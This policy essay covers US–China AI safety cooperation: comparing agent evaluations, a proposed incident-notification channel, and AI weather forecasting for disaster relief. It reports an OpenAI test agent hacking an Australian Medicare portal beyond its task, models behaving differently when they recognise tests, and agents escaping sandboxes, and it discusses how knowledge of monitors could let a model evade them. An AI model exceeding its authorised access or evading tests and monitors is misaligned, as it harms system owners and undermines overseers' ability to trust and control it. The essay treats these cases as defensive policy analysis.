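The American half of the comparison is badly out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from nine executive branch documents, the most prominent of which was the Biden order that Trump later revoked. The finding on reliability is more likely to still hold, because it rests on the standards agency's risk framework. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers biological and chemical weapons, appeared after the researchers had collected their documents, so the gap on dangerous abilities has probably narrowed.

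### A poll of former officials and safety experts

Agreement on paper doesn't mean that officials can get anything done. Before the Washington summit of September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, polled seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. He also polled six people involved in unofficial dialogues on AI safety, for the same article in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

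Each person rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on how likely government talks were to make real progress on the topic and on how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks. Some of the topics came from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the document study.

Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it was feasible. Among the former officials, only two topics scored above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix security flaws in open-source software. The safety experts were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

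Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

The former officials have some reason for their pessimism. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the two governments promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for their own companies. Whether a hack broke the promise depended on the hacker's intent, which neither government trusted the other to judge, and the promise did not last. The safety experts know more about the technology, but most have not had to negotiate with a government, so the officials' judgement about what is feasible should probably count for more.

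Thirteen people is a very small sample, however. If one former official had rated a topic one point higher, the group's average would have risen by 0.14. Kimmel chose the participants through professional contacts and referrals, and the first group was entirely American. Chinese officials might have ranked the topics quite differently.

The poll's most highly rated topics include biological and chemical weapons, but Bucknall and colleagues think these are among the subjects where comparing tests could reveal the most sensitive knowledge. The two governments could start by discussing decisions instead of test questions. Each could explain which abilities it tests for, what result would stop a release and who makes that decision. An American official could say that a model fails if it helps a novice complete a certain stage of making a pathogen, without describing that stage in any detail.

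Fixing open-source software raises a similar problem, because an unrepaired flaw is useful to an attacker. The two sides could avoid this problem by reporting flaws directly to the software's maintainers, who could then fix them for everyone. Neither country would have to explain how its model had found the flaws.

### The Singapore Consensus and aviation safety

Scientists and companies from both countries have also drawn up a common research agenda. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which followed a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May, days after the Beijing summit. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the result in July.

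They divide the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use and preparing society for failures. The last of these is new as a separate heading this year, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also single out three urgent problems:

- **Misuse:** criminals are using AI more often for cyberattacks and sexual abuse images, and several developers can no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help with biological weapons.
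- **Open-weight models:** these are only about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and users can remove their safeguards.
- **Models that undermine testing:** some models recognise tests and behave differently in them.

The third problem affects any exchange of test results. When Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment. American and Chinese testers both need tests that models can't recognise, and better tests of this kind would not by themselves make a model more capable.

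Bengio and colleagues argue that rivals can share such work because some safety advances offer very little competitive advantage. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for the same customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. They add that a few widely reported accidents can make people everywhere afraid of a technology, so one company's failure can cost its competitors sales.

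Companies selling similar products have good reason to share safety knowledge. If a Chinese AI booking agent empties its users' bank accounts, people may stop trusting American ones too. The comparison with aviation is less convincing for governments. An American general may reasonably worry that a Chinese hacking agent that makes fewer mistakes will be used against the United States, while Boeing has no such worry about a safer Airbus. The public also usually hears about an air crash within hours, while an AI developer can keep a failed test secret.

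The Singapore group allows for part of this by excluding sensitive intellectual property. But it cites Bucknall and colleagues to support cooperation on "certain" risk evaluations, although they had found evaluations harder to share than protocols or verification. The choice of evaluations therefore matters. Bengio and colleagues' first example of cooperation is the more modest step of sharing carefully defined thresholds for unacceptable risk, which would suit the talks on biological and chemical weapons described above.

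### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links with the Soviet Union, a far more dangerous rival than China. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, usually by requiring a code. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had a selfish reason to help make Soviet weapons safer.

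Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, give a second reason. Because the early devices were so simple, the Americans were able to share the general idea of the lock without revealing sensitive details of the bombs it protected. They didn't need to reveal any codes either, since a person can understand how a lock works without being able to open a particular one.

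Many AI safety methods are hard to separate from a model's capabilities. A permissive action link doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the model and makes it better at many tasks. The methods that most resemble a permissive action link stay outside the model, such as a sandbox, a program that checks an agent's actions, and a rule that gives an agent only the permissions it needs for its task. Bengio and colleagues list this last rule, known as least privilege, among ten principles for managing agents.

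The Americans could describe such safeguards in outline and keep the exact settings secret. An attacker who knew exactly which actions set off an alarm could avoid them, and a future model trained on descriptions of the alarm might do the same. But a short description may be less useful than it was in the 1960s, because modern monitoring systems are complicated. Chinese engineers might need detailed help to build one that works, which would bring them closer to the secrets.

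American and Soviet scientists cooperated more closely later in the Cold War. In the Joint Verification Experiment, they worked together on methods of checking nuclear tests, which helped their governments make progress on arms control. This required more than explaining a device. Scientists might work up to similar cooperation on AI, but comparing two existing tests would be an easier start.

### Comparing two tests of an agent

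Suppose an American and a Chinese institute both test whether agents stay within their authorised scope. The American one could be CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and the Chinese one CAICT. Each asks an agent to repair a payroll program. The agent is allowed to read and change only one folder. Elsewhere on the simulated computer, the testers have left a password that would make the job easier but also open the company's customer records.

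The institutes need a model that both can test without handing over anything secret. An open-weight model is ideal because anyone can download the same files. Both countries have already tested open models. CAISI has tested DeepSeek's, and The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) mentions a Chinese government-affiliated think tank that checked 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks.

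Each institute runs its test 1,000 times. In this invented example, the Americans report that the agent left its folder in 12 runs, and the Chinese report 40. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from chance or from the tests. One can check how likely chance is by calculating the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the institutes repeated the tests:

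√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.2% and 4.0%, and n₁ and n₂ are both 1,000. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. The 2.8-point gap is about four times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The institutes then compare their scoring rules. The Americans counted a failure only when the agent got out of its folder, while the Chinese also counted attempts that the computer had blocked. When the Chinese rescore their runs under the American rule, they find 15 failures. The gap is now 0.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.5, so chance could easily account for it. If the institutes had not shared their scoring rules, each might have suspected the other of running a careless test or inventing its results.

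The Chinese rule fits the working definition of AI safety better, because an agent that tries to leave its folder has already done something it wasn't designed to do. The American rule partly measures how well the folder is locked. The Americans could adopt the Chinese rule immediately without learning anything about how to build a better model.

The institutes could divide their knowledge roughly as follows:

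| Knowledge | Exchange or keep? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aims of the test | Exchange | They reveal little beyond which failures worry the institute |
| Scoring rules | Exchange | Nobody can interpret the results without them |
| Reporting format | Exchange | It lets each side compare like with like |
| Aggregate failure rates | Exchange, starting with open-weight models | They show how often agents stray, not how to make them do it |
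| Model weights | Keep | Anyone who has them can run and change the model |
| Test items | Keep | Developers could train on them, and some may describe real networks |
| Ways of drawing out dangerous abilities | Keep | They could make the rival's models more capable |

Keeping the test items secret makes it harder for the other side to judge the test. Each institute could therefore share a few items it no longer uses, such as the payroll task. The other side could then see what a typical item looks like, and the current items would stay out of training data.

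The reporting format is more difficult. Bengio and colleagues want evaluation reports to describe the system's version and surroundings, the task, what counts as success, the assumptions that link the result to a risk, and how the testers drew out the model's abilities. But Bucknall and colleagues consider the last item particularly sensitive. The institutes could report how many attempts they allowed, how long they spent and which tools the agent had, while keeping the prompts secret. Readers could then judge how thorough the test was, although outsiders couldn't repeat it exactly.

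The next step would be to share failure rates for each country's closed models, and both governments would hesitate. The institutes could exchange figures on unwanted behavior, such as an agent trying to leave its folder in 3% of runs, and withhold figures that show a model could be used as a weapon, such as an agent breaking out of a well-defended network in 80% of its attempts.

Neither side could check the other's figures for closed models by rerunning the test. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure computing environments that can keep test data private during an evaluation. A more mature version might let the Chinese institute run its test on an American model without seeing the weights, and without the Americans seeing the questions. For now, the institutes could confirm each other's results only on open-weight models.

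Even this limited exchange would help the other side a little. A Chinese developer could use the agreed scoring rules to train an agent that strays less often, and customers would probably prefer it to the old one. The new agent would also be less likely to enter an American company's computers without permission.

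## Warning each other of AI incidents

Even a well-tested AI agent will sometimes get into a computer that nobody meant it to access, and that computer may belong to a rival country. An incident channel lets one government tell the other that a harmful event was an accident, or that a danger is spreading, before the other draws the wrong conclusion. Trump and Xi agreed to set up such a channel in September 2026. Xi and his foreign minister already seemed serious about an emergency line for AI when they met the Americans near San Francisco in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

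### What a warning can prevent

An American naval drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea might head towards a Chinese ship, whose captain couldn't tell whether it was lost or attacking. A Lawfare article describes a similar malfunction, in which the US military would want to tell the Chinese military that the drone's behaviour was unintended. In another of the article's examples, China learns that an AI system in a third country is accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Neither the US nor China is to blame in that case, but they may have only minutes to act together.

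The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who both took part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents, but he also warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. Officials can't use a hotline to stop an exchange that is over in seconds, but they might use it to prevent another.

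A warning also depends on the sender knowing that something has gone wrong. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to a CNN report retold in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026). Nobody could have warned Beijing about the error before finding it. A channel for questions as well as warnings might have helped, but an officer who suspects a secret nuclear shipment is unlikely to ask Beijing about it.

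### From a company's alarm to a foreign government

Suppose an American company is testing an agent, and the agent escapes into the computers that schedule the cranes at a Chinese port. The company can't warn anyone until it notices the escape, and because it may be running thousands of agents at once, the port may well notice first. Chinese officials would then be looking for an attacker while the American government still did not know about the escape.

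The company then has to tell its own government. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must send updates every four weeks until they have resolved it and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Those deadlines suit a regulator who wants to learn from accidents, but they are too long when an incident is still causing harm, such as keeping a port's cranes out of action.

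The industry analyst Paul Triolo argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments need domestic rules on company reporting before they can agree on when to notify each other. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies and found that 60% of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on novel risks from their products. Chinese companies may tell their regulator things they don't publish, so these figures don't show how much the Chinese government knows. But Americans would probably depend on that government for news of a Chinese accident, while Chinese officials can read about many American accidents in the press.

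After an AI incident, an American official has to decide whether to notify China. Without a written threshold for doing so, that official will probably consult other agencies, and the intelligence services and trade negotiators may each have a reason to wait. If the official decides to notify China, the message should go to a named office that is staffed at all hours.

The Chinese duty officer then acknowledges the message. The officer only has to confirm that it has arrived and say who is dealing with it, so there shouldn't be any need to ask a minister what China thinks of the incident. People write first notices in a hurry and will often get something wrong, so in the follow-up the Americans correct their first account as the company learns more. The Chinese also say whether the intrusion has stopped.

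### The IAPS proposal

After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which gives provisional recommendations for such a channel. The paper defines an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Its examples include a malfunctioning autonomous system, the theft of a frontier model's weights by non-state actors, and a hijacked AI system that attacks infrastructure in several countries. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

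They suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with support from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control messages with Moscow, and CAISI has testing agreements with major developers. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration could lead so that messages reach technical staff quickly.

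Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies for these warnings because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. This makes sense for a warning about an AI agent in a port's computers, but a warship's captain needs to hear about a stray drone through a military channel. In another IAPS report, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world.

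A notice would contain only factual, technical information. The two governments would still have to agree on a template, for which Elmgren and Koh suggest drawing on existing work such as the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. The EU code asks companies for the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and the root cause. A company will rarely know the root cause on the first day, so a first notice about the port might read:

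> An AI agent under test at an American company entered the port's crane scheduling system at 03:10 Beijing time. The company stopped the agent at 09:40. The agent copied about 200 files, and the company has found no sign that it changed any. The US government did not order this. The next update will come within 12 hours.

The proposal excludes enforceable commitments, intelligence exchange, disputes over AI governance, and attribution (establishing who was responsible for an event). Clearly hostile incidents that one side attributes to the other state would go through different mechanisms. Excluding accusations will help keep the channel calm, but the most useful sentence in the port notice, that the US government did not order the intrusion, is a statement about responsibility. The rules would have to let a sender accept or deny responsibility for its own side. They should also let the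 sender use the channel when the victim already suspects an attack, because an explanation matters most then.

Elmgren and Koh of IAPS propose three tiers of use for the channel, drawing on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as a continuous exchange for learning and prevention, and an incident report as a formal notice to a government body. Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges between emergencies to keep the staff in practice.

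### What the governments have made public

A week after Bessent's speech of 10 November 2026, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. Public accounts of the Shenzhen summit two days later didn't specify these details either.

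American experts have suggested very different thresholds for a warning. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson said both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

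If the victims of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required several notices, while Chan's might have required none. A low threshold could overwhelm the staff with minor cases, but with a high one, years might pass without a message, and nobody would know whether the channel still worked.

Staffing is also undecided. Triolo thinks the work would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes, but the agreement came out of talks led by finance and trade officials. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through.

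### Maritime talks and nuclear notices

The two militaries already talk about accidents at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998. Officers meet on a schedule, not in response to particular events, to review encounters between their ships and aircraft and the rules for handling them. In 2026 they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, the same week as the Shenzhen summit, as Global Times (2026) reported.

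Godek and Elmgren use the MMCA as a model for a standing AI dialogue, which would develop shared definitions, exchange information, establish notification procedures and review incidents. Such a body could work out why an agent strayed into a port, but it would meet too rarely to pass on the first warning. Political disputes could also interrupt it. China cancelled the MMCA meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

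The emergency lines have a worse record. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries require 48 hours' notice. China did not use the link during Pelosi's visit or in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

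The United States and the Soviet Union set clearer triggers for notification in their 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The same applied if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. A country could therefore report an incident before it understood the cause, which would also suit a Chinese port that had found an unknown AI agent in its computers.

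A 1988 agreement leaves even less to officials' judgement because it covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. It requires at least 24 hours' notice, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, it said it would keep sending these notices.

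Although AI accidents cannot be announced in advance, the two governments could notify each other before large tests of AI agents' hacking abilities. The notices could include the internet addresses from which an agent would probably connect if it strayed outside the test. Companies might object to revealing their test schedules, and a spy could disguise an attack as part of an announced test. But the notices would give the offices that exchange them regular practice with messages less sensitive than an admission of fault.

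### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

An accident involving an American company and a friendly government shows how long a warning can take. In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

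Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare.

| Event | Date in Canberra | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of it | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
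| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 days |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | About 35 hours |
| They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 15 September | 4 days |
| The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 4 days |

If the Medicare portal had belonged to a Chinese health authority, no diplomatic channel would have made OpenAI notice the intrusion sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company found it only because it was reviewing old test runs, which it began doing after the Hugging Face break-in. Up to 54 of the 92 days passed before OpenAI had a record of the event.

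The next 29 days would probably have been lost too. OpenAI said it had spent them "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If an American rule had required a report within 15 days of 12 August, the US government would have heard by 27 August, two weeks before the Australian government did. The rule would also have to cover minor intrusions, since Australian ministers considered the impact low.

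A channel would have helped most by getting the warning delivered faster. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* notes that OpenAI wrote to a generic address that staff checked once a day. A duty officer could have saved a day and a half. The warning started with engineers in Canberra and took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. A warning to Beijing would start near the top, and officials would then have to find the people who ran the server. Leaders might be discussing a possible American attack before any engineer had looked at the logs.

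The US government would also have had to decide when to tell China. That decision didn't arise in the Australian case because OpenAI wrote to Services Australia directly. By 10 September, American officials were preparing for Xi's state visit, which began on the 23rd. They could easily have decided to delay an awkward admission until he had gone home.

The incident may not even have qualified for a warning. It met Triolo's threshold, but it caused no large-scale danger, so it didn't meet Chan's or that of Elmgren and Koh. Triolo's threshold seems better here, because Chinese investigators who found that an American program had taken files from a government health server would probably suspect espionage, however small the damage. A sensible rule would therefore consider both the harm an event does and how it is likely to look to the victim.

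Australia is a US ally, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the manner of notification unacceptable. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop practical ways for AI developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour.

### Objections to a channel

A notice may reveal a weakness. If the United States reports that an agent escaped, China learns something about the agent's abilities and the company's safeguards. The sender can limit how much it reveals. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* argues that AI diplomacy doesn't require the two sides to share model weights, source code or classified data. In the port case, the Americans could say which flaw the agent had used, so that the port could fix it, without explaining how the agent had found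 it. They would still reveal that an American model could find such a flaw, and they may be unwilling to reveal that much about a military system.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". A voluntary channel used only to share information would not limit any capability, so it should be easier to accept than a treaty.

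A government could also lie, by attacking deliberately and then reporting an accident. How far a notice should reassure its recipient depends on how often a liar would send one. Suppose China finds an American agent in a government network and puts the chance of an accident at 20%. Suppose also that the Americans would send a notice after 90% of real accidents and after half of their deliberate attacks. Given a notice, the chance of an accident is

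(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.31

China should still think an attack more likely than an accident. If the Americans would send a false notice after only 5% of their attacks, the chance that the incident was an accident rises to about 82%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the channel needs ways to make lying harder.

Details that the victim can check would help a little. For example, OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had created a small test file on the server, and analysts could look for that file in their own records. But a spy agency would also know such details about its own attack. The company's test logs would be better evidence, especially if outsiders could examine them, as METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face break-in. Such a review takes weeks, so on the first day China would have to judge mainly by whether the intrusion stopped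 and whether earlier notices had proved true.

Given the record of the existing hotlines, the most serious worry is that one side will not answer. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* attributes part of the problem on the Chinese side to highly centralised decisions and a reluctance to pass bad news upward. American leaders may misread a delayed reply as a sign that China is preparing to retaliate, when an official in Beijing is still waiting for permission to answer.

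An automatic receipt would at least show that the message had arrived. The two sides could also agree in advance how long a substantive answer might take, perhaps in a joint crisis manual like the one *Avoiding the Abyss* (Swaine, 2024) proposes. An unanswered notice may still be useful, since officials may act on it without replying. The two offices could exchange a test message every week, even when their governments are quarrelling, to check that someone is reading.

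## Climate and disaster relief

The incident channel is meant for AI systems that go wrong. Some American and Chinese experts also want their countries to use working AI systems together, for example to forecast floods or map damaged buildings after an earthquake. Weather services that build a flood model are trying to prevent drownings, with AI as just one of their tools, whereas engineers who compare tests of an agent are trying to make the agent itself safer.

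Work on AI for climate and disaster relief overlaps a little with AI safety. A flood model that misses floods fails at the task it was built for, so its owners have to test it like any other AI system. But a successful flood project wouldn't show that the two governments can talk about AI agents that hack, and a government might even agree to the project to avoid that discussion.

### Four tests of mutual benefit

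Governments describe almost any joint project as mutually beneficial. The phrase means more if a project has to pass four tests:

1. Both countries gain something they want, such as earlier typhoon warnings.
2. Each country has data or skill that the other lacks.
3. Little of what crosses the border would help the other country's armed forces.
4. The work can survive a political quarrel.

A joint project is unnecessary if only one country has something to offer, because that country can publish or sell it. The hardest test is probably whether a project can continue through a dispute between the two countries. China suspended climate talks with the United States in 2022 because of an unrelated dispute over Taiwan.

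### Proposals from scholars and former officials

On 14 May 2026, the first day of the Beijing summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University published *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, which lists civilian uses of AI on which the two countries could work together (Sun, 2026). These include disaster forecasting, extreme weather modelling and emergency response. Sun wants pilot projects within existing United Nations frameworks, in fields that also include climate monitoring, farming and disease forecasting. He expects this cooperation to improve relations only modestly. He doesn't say which agencies would do the work, what data they would need or who would pay.

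Former officials and experts from both countries had made a narrower proposal after meeting in Beijing in October 2025. Their consensus agreement, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), recommends continued discussion of climate financing and renewable energy, where national security matters less. It also recommends joint research on AI models for health care, biotechnology and green technology. The recommendations do not include disaster relief. The China-U.S. Green Fund co-hosted the meeting and its chairman led the Chinese delegation, which may partly explain the interest in finance and equipment.

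Green technology can be sensitive too. The group suggested, for example, that Chinese companies supply batteries for American power grids and data centres, but in early 2024 the American utility Duke Energy said it would remove Chinese batteries from a Marine Corps base after members of Congress objected.

Sixth Tone's *Experts Push for Joint US-China Action on Climate and AI* describes a roundtable in Shanghai where the Chinese researcher Wang Tianchan argued that the two countries have complementary strengths. He said the United States has data and advanced algorithms, while China has experience using AI commercially. This division doesn't fit weather forecasting very well, since both countries have good algorithms and use them every day.

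None of these people speaks for a government. But the September 2026 agreement provides for an exchange of views on the "risks and benefits" of AI, so officials could discuss floods or typhoons without a new mandate.

### How an AI model forecasts the weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move between them, which requires a supercomputer. An AI model instead learns from past weather. Most developers train their models on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather over several decades, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining old observations with a physics model.

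During training, the model learns to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, often six, from its state at one moment. If x(t) is the state of the atmosphere now and f is the trained model, the first two steps are

x̂(t + 6 h) = f(x(t))

x̂(t + 12 h) = f(x̂(t + 6 h))

The hat marks a forecast. The second step uses the model's own output as input, so any error in the first step affects every later step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

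Developers have found ways to limit the errors that build up when a model forecasts in repeated steps. According to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, uses separate models for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. It can therefore forecast 31 hours ahead in three steps (24 + 6 + 1) instead of 31 one-hour steps. FuXi, another Chinese system, uses separate models for days 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15.

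A trained AI weather model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. But most of these models still need a physics-based system to turn the latest observations into a starting point, so they depend on thermometers, balloons and satellites as much as the older models do.

American and Chinese developers built their first successful AI weather forecasting systems at about the same time. The American chipmaker Nvidia introduced FourCastNet in 2022, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed later that year. A timeline by ECMWF (2026) dates FengWu, built by Chinese academics and Shanghai's weather bureau, to April 2023 and Nvidia's successor to FourCastNet to June 2023. Huawei and Google both trained their models on ERA5, a dataset that ECMWF lets anyone download, so neither needed an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

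### The systems now in use

ECMWF put its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into regular service on 25 February 2025. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS beats the centre's physics model on most variables, with errors 5 to 15% lower in the medium range (up to about two weeks ahead). A second version went into service in May 2026, together with an upgrade of the physics model. ECMWF aims to combine the two approaches rather than replace the physics-based one, according to its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026).

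The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the national weather service, launched three global weather models on 17 December 2025. The first is an AI model that makes a single forecast with up to 99.7% less computing than its conventional counterpart, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). NOAA built it by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025). The second is an AI ensemble, which produces many slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. Unofficial Networks (2025) reports that it extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours. The third combines this ensemble with a physics-based one.

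Two days later the China Meteorological Administration (CMA) announced a new model, Fengyuan, and upgrades to three others (CGTN, 2025). Fengqing makes global forecasts for the coming days, Fenglei predicts rain over the next few hours, and Fengshun looks weeks to months ahead. The CMA developed Fengqing with Tsinghua University in 2024. *Performance Evaluation on Operational Application of the AI-Based Global Short-and Medium-Range Forecasting* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fengqing's designers combined AI with physics, partly by penalising the model in training when its forecasts violated the conservation of energy.

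Chinese officials say Fenglei is markedly better than their earlier products at forecasting downpours of more than 50 millimetres an hour, and that it correctly predicted a sudden severe storm in Beijing in June 2025. China Daily, which carried these claims, also quoted a Chinese expert as saying that extreme weather in the north remains especially hard to predict. No independent check of the Fenglei figures is known. The CMA seems interested in better testing. In April 2026 it began a second programme to compare AI forecasting models under a standard evaluation (WMO, *The 2nd AI Meteorological Forecasting Model Demonstration Program of CMA launched*, 2026). In May, Li, Gong and Cao (2026) presented an evaluation of Fengqing at a scientific conference in Europe.

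### Can AI predict weather it has never seen?

Relief agencies care most about extreme events, but an AI model has few or none of these in its training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) used the highest and lowest values for each place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017 as records, then identified later weather that broke them. For 2020 alone, it reported 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each point on the map separately.

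GraphCast and FuXi forecast ordinary temperatures more accurately than ECMWF's high-resolution physics model, and all three AI models, including Pangu-Weather, forecast ordinary winds more accurately. The physics model did better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew as the weather went further beyond the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating and that nobody should yet rely on them alone for early warnings.

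Several groups challenged this conclusion in October, objecting mainly that these AI models forecast an average. Suppose a town's heat record is 41°C, and tomorrow is equally likely to bring 38°C or 43°C. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the mean, 40.5°C, which is below the record even though the chance of a record is 50%. A physics model run once forecasts a single possible future, so it sometimes predicts a record.

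An ensemble avoids the problem because forecasters can count how many of its members exceed the record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2, a Google model.

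The difference matters to a city deciding whether to prepare. If opening cooling centres costs $1 million and prevents $20 million of harm in record heat, opening them makes sense whenever the chance of a record is above 5%. In an ensemble of 50 forecasts, three above the record would be enough. If none of the 50 is above the record and record heat still comes, the city will have kept the centres closed when people need them most. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any precaution that costs much less than the harm it prevents.

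However, weather services usually correct a physics ensemble before issuing it. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, the ensemble entirely missed only 9 to 16% of the records, about as few as the AI models. But three days ahead, the corrected ensemble predicted records about 39% more often than they occurred, while WeatherNext 2 came within about 3% of the actual number.

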